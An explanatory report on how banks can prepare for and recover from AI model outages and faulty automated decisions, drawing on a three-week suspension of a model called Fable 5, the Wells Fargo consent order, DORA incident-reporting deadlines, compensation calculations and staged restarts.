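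Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government measures, records that the order ended on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for nearly three weeks. The direct damage to finance was probably small, because few banks can have depended on a model that had been available for only three days. But a bank that had relied on the model to make credit decisions for a year would have had no more warning. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reports that the episode is pushing banks outside the United States to use more than one supplier.

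A second supplier is the most expensive protection, and this case did not require one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. A bank could have switched to Opus 4.8 that evening if it had already tested its instructions and tools with that model. The cheapest way to stay ready is to run a small share of everyday cases through both models and compare the decisions. The bank should know before it has to rely on the second model whether that model would, for example, refuse twice as many loans. A fallback from the same supplier is useless if the whole company becomes unavailable, so a bank needs a second supplier, or a model of its own, for anything it can't suspend for a few weeks.

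Anthropic had also added a filter to the returning model that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. A bank whose agent writes database queries could therefore end up with Fable 5 handling most cases and Opus 4.8 handling the rest. The bank would have to retest the combination and record which model answered for each decision.

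Breeden has asked whether important firms should have completely separate back-up systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems from bare machines. She also raised the possibility that one institution could take over another's basic functions, as in a 2022 Ukrainian programme. She was thinking of cyber attacks, but a separate back-up would also help a bank whose model supplier suddenly became unavailable, while another bank could help only if it did not rent the same model.

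### Wells Fargo's frozen accounts

The American bank Wells Fargo let a harmful fraud filter run for years, affecting more than a million customers. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) found that from at least 2011 until October 2016, when the bank believed that one deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the customer's entire account and all her other accounts there. Customers could not reach any of the money in them for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it.

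In its press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter", but according to the order, the filter picked out suspect accounts "for employee review", so these were not fully autonomous decisions. That makes the case more worrying, because employees were part of the process for at least five years and the freezes continued. The review may have been superficial, but even a careful employee who correctly identified one bad deposit would have harmed the customer by following the bank's practice of freezing everything.

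Much of the harm therefore came from how the bank responded to alerts. The bank later began to hold only the suspect deposit where that was enough to prevent further fraud, and the order required it to keep doing so. If a customer has $3,000 in her account and pays in a doubtful cheque for $400, holding only the cheque leaves her with $3,000 for rent and food. A false alarm then does her much less harm, even if the filter is no more accurate.

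Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the findings. It had to pay each affected customer, or each group of joint owners, at least $150, and the total for the freezes exceeded $160 million. The order, which came six years after the practice ended, describes these payments as still in progress. (The order also covered car loans, mortgages and fees, and its $1.7 billion penalty was for all of them together.)

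### Finding and paying everyone affected

The order required Wells Fargo to help the CFPB identify and locate every affected customer and determine how much each had been harmed. A firm that relies on complaints cannot do this, because many people never complain. With decision records, it can start from the fault and look up the customers whose decisions were affected.

Suppose a faulty update to a fraud engine runs from 9:00 to 11:30 and raises the share of declined payments from 2% to 6%. At 200 payments a second, the engine makes 1.8 million decisions in that time and declines 108,000 payments. About 36,000 of these would have been declined anyway, but a search for the faulty version number finds all 108,000. To identify the 72,000 wrong ones, the bank runs the stored inputs through the previous version and marks every declined payment that the previous version would have accepted. The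 bank should also look for payments that the faulty version accepted and the previous version would have declined, since some may be fraud that customers haven't noticed yet.

If the bank pays £10 for each wrong decline, the total is £720,000. Paying £10 for all 108,000 declines would cost £360,000 more but needs no investigation. If investigating costs more than about £3.30 per case, the bank saves money by paying everyone, though it might still want to exclude obvious criminals.

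A flat payment is quick, but it undercompensates the customers who lost most. A flat £10 doesn't cover the loss of a tenant who paid a £50 late fee because of the block. A sensible scheme pays the flat amount automatically and lets customers claim larger losses afterwards. The order against Wells Fargo set a minimum payment of $150 and barred the bank from requiring customers to give up any legal rights in return.

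Compensation is harder for credit. A lender can rerun the applications it refused and offer loans to the applicants it should have approved, but some of them will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The difference in interest is a fair measure of their loss. If a lender finds the fault after it has deleted the records, it can't tell whom to pay.

### What a firm has to report in Europe

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major incidents in their computer systems. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines. In the example below, a bank notices a fault at 16:00 on a Friday, classifies it as major at 20:00 and submits each report at its deadline.

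| Report | Deadline | In the example | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Four hours after classification, and at most 24 hours after the firm became aware | Friday, midnight | When and how the firm detected the incident; countries affected; whether it activated its continuity plan |
| Intermediate | 72 hours after the initial report | Monday, midnight | When the incident began; processes affected; effect on clients' finances; temporary measures |
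| Final | One month after the latest intermediate report | About a month later | Root causes; when the firm fixed them; costs and money recovered |

Banks get no extra time at weekends for the first two reports. If a firm takes more than 24 hours to classify an incident as major, it must send the first report within four hours of classifying it, so slow classification delays that report. The firm must also send an updated intermediate report once normal business resumes.

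DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A fraud engine that crashes fits this definition much better than a credit model that runs smoothly but refuses too many women. The credit model's fault may do more harm, yet the firm might not have to report it under DORA.

The reports record when each incident began, was discovered and ended, so supervisors could publish average delays without naming any firm.

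### Evidence needed before a restart

Wells Fargo's order also describes a repair that failed. The bank used a formula to decide whether struggling mortgage borrowers qualified for easier terms. The formula overstated lawyers' fees, so the bank sometimes failed to offer those terms to people who qualified. The bank noticed the error in late 2013, decided that it had not affected the results and tried to correct it. In March 2018 it discovered that the correction hadn't worked. Borrowers on about 3,200 mortgage accounts were harmed, some through wrongful foreclosure, and the bank is paying them roughly $77.2 million, an average of about $24,000 per account.

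Rerunning the refused cases would probably have exposed both mistakes. Before a restart, engineers should reproduce the fault on a test copy and show that the repair removes it. The repaired system must decide the failed cases correctly and give the same results as before on a sample of the others. If the system is an agent, engineers need to run each case several times, because a single correct answer may be luck.

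The firm can then return the model to service in stages. It first runs the model in "shadow mode", where the model decides on live cases but only the fallback's decisions take effect, so the model's mistakes harm nobody. This is less informative for an agent that shops or negotiates, because sellers can't respond to offers the agent doesn't send. Next, the model handles perhaps 1% of cases with low limits, then 10%, then all of them. The firm should choose the first 1% at random, since a trial with only long-standing customers would show little about how the model treats new ones.

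Each stage has to last long enough to reveal a fault. If the true rate of wrong blocks is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* genuine payments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that it wrongly blocks fewer than one genuine payment in 1,000, the bank needs to see about 3,000 genuine payments with no wrong block. At 1% of 200 payments a second, the engine handles 3,000 in 25 minutes. Reaching 3,000 for a group that makes up 5% of customers takes over eight hours. Staff also have to find out which blocks were wrong, which may take a day or more. A credit model takes even longer to check, because defaults appear only after months.

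Payments and orders that queued up during the stop may be out of date by the restart. A tenant whose payment was held may have paid her landlord in another way, so releasing the held payment would pay him twice. Old trading orders may have prices that no longer make sense. The firm should cancel old orders and ask customers to confirm old payments. It should also lower its limits for the first hours after the restart.

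### What drills should measure

The FSB's draft encourages firms to include AI scenarios in their tests and exercises, and to plan for business continuity when they depend on outside suppliers. Most of the work comes after the model has stopped, so drills should continue past that point. The firm should also measure how long the fallback takes to start, how many cases an hour it can handle, and how many honest customers it blocks.

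The most revealing test of a fallback is to run part of the business on it for an hour, at a quiet time and with the main model on standby. A bank that expects each analyst to clear 12 cases an hour may find that they average seven, because half of them no longer have access to the review software. At that rate, it would need more than 1,000 analysts instead of 600 to handle its 7,200 cases an hour.

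Staff can practise the later steps without touching any live system. They can send a small instant payment to an account at another bank and time the recall. They can also pick a model version at random and try to list every customer whose payment it declined on a given day. If compiling the list takes three weeks, the bank has found a weakness in its records when no customer is waiting for compensation.
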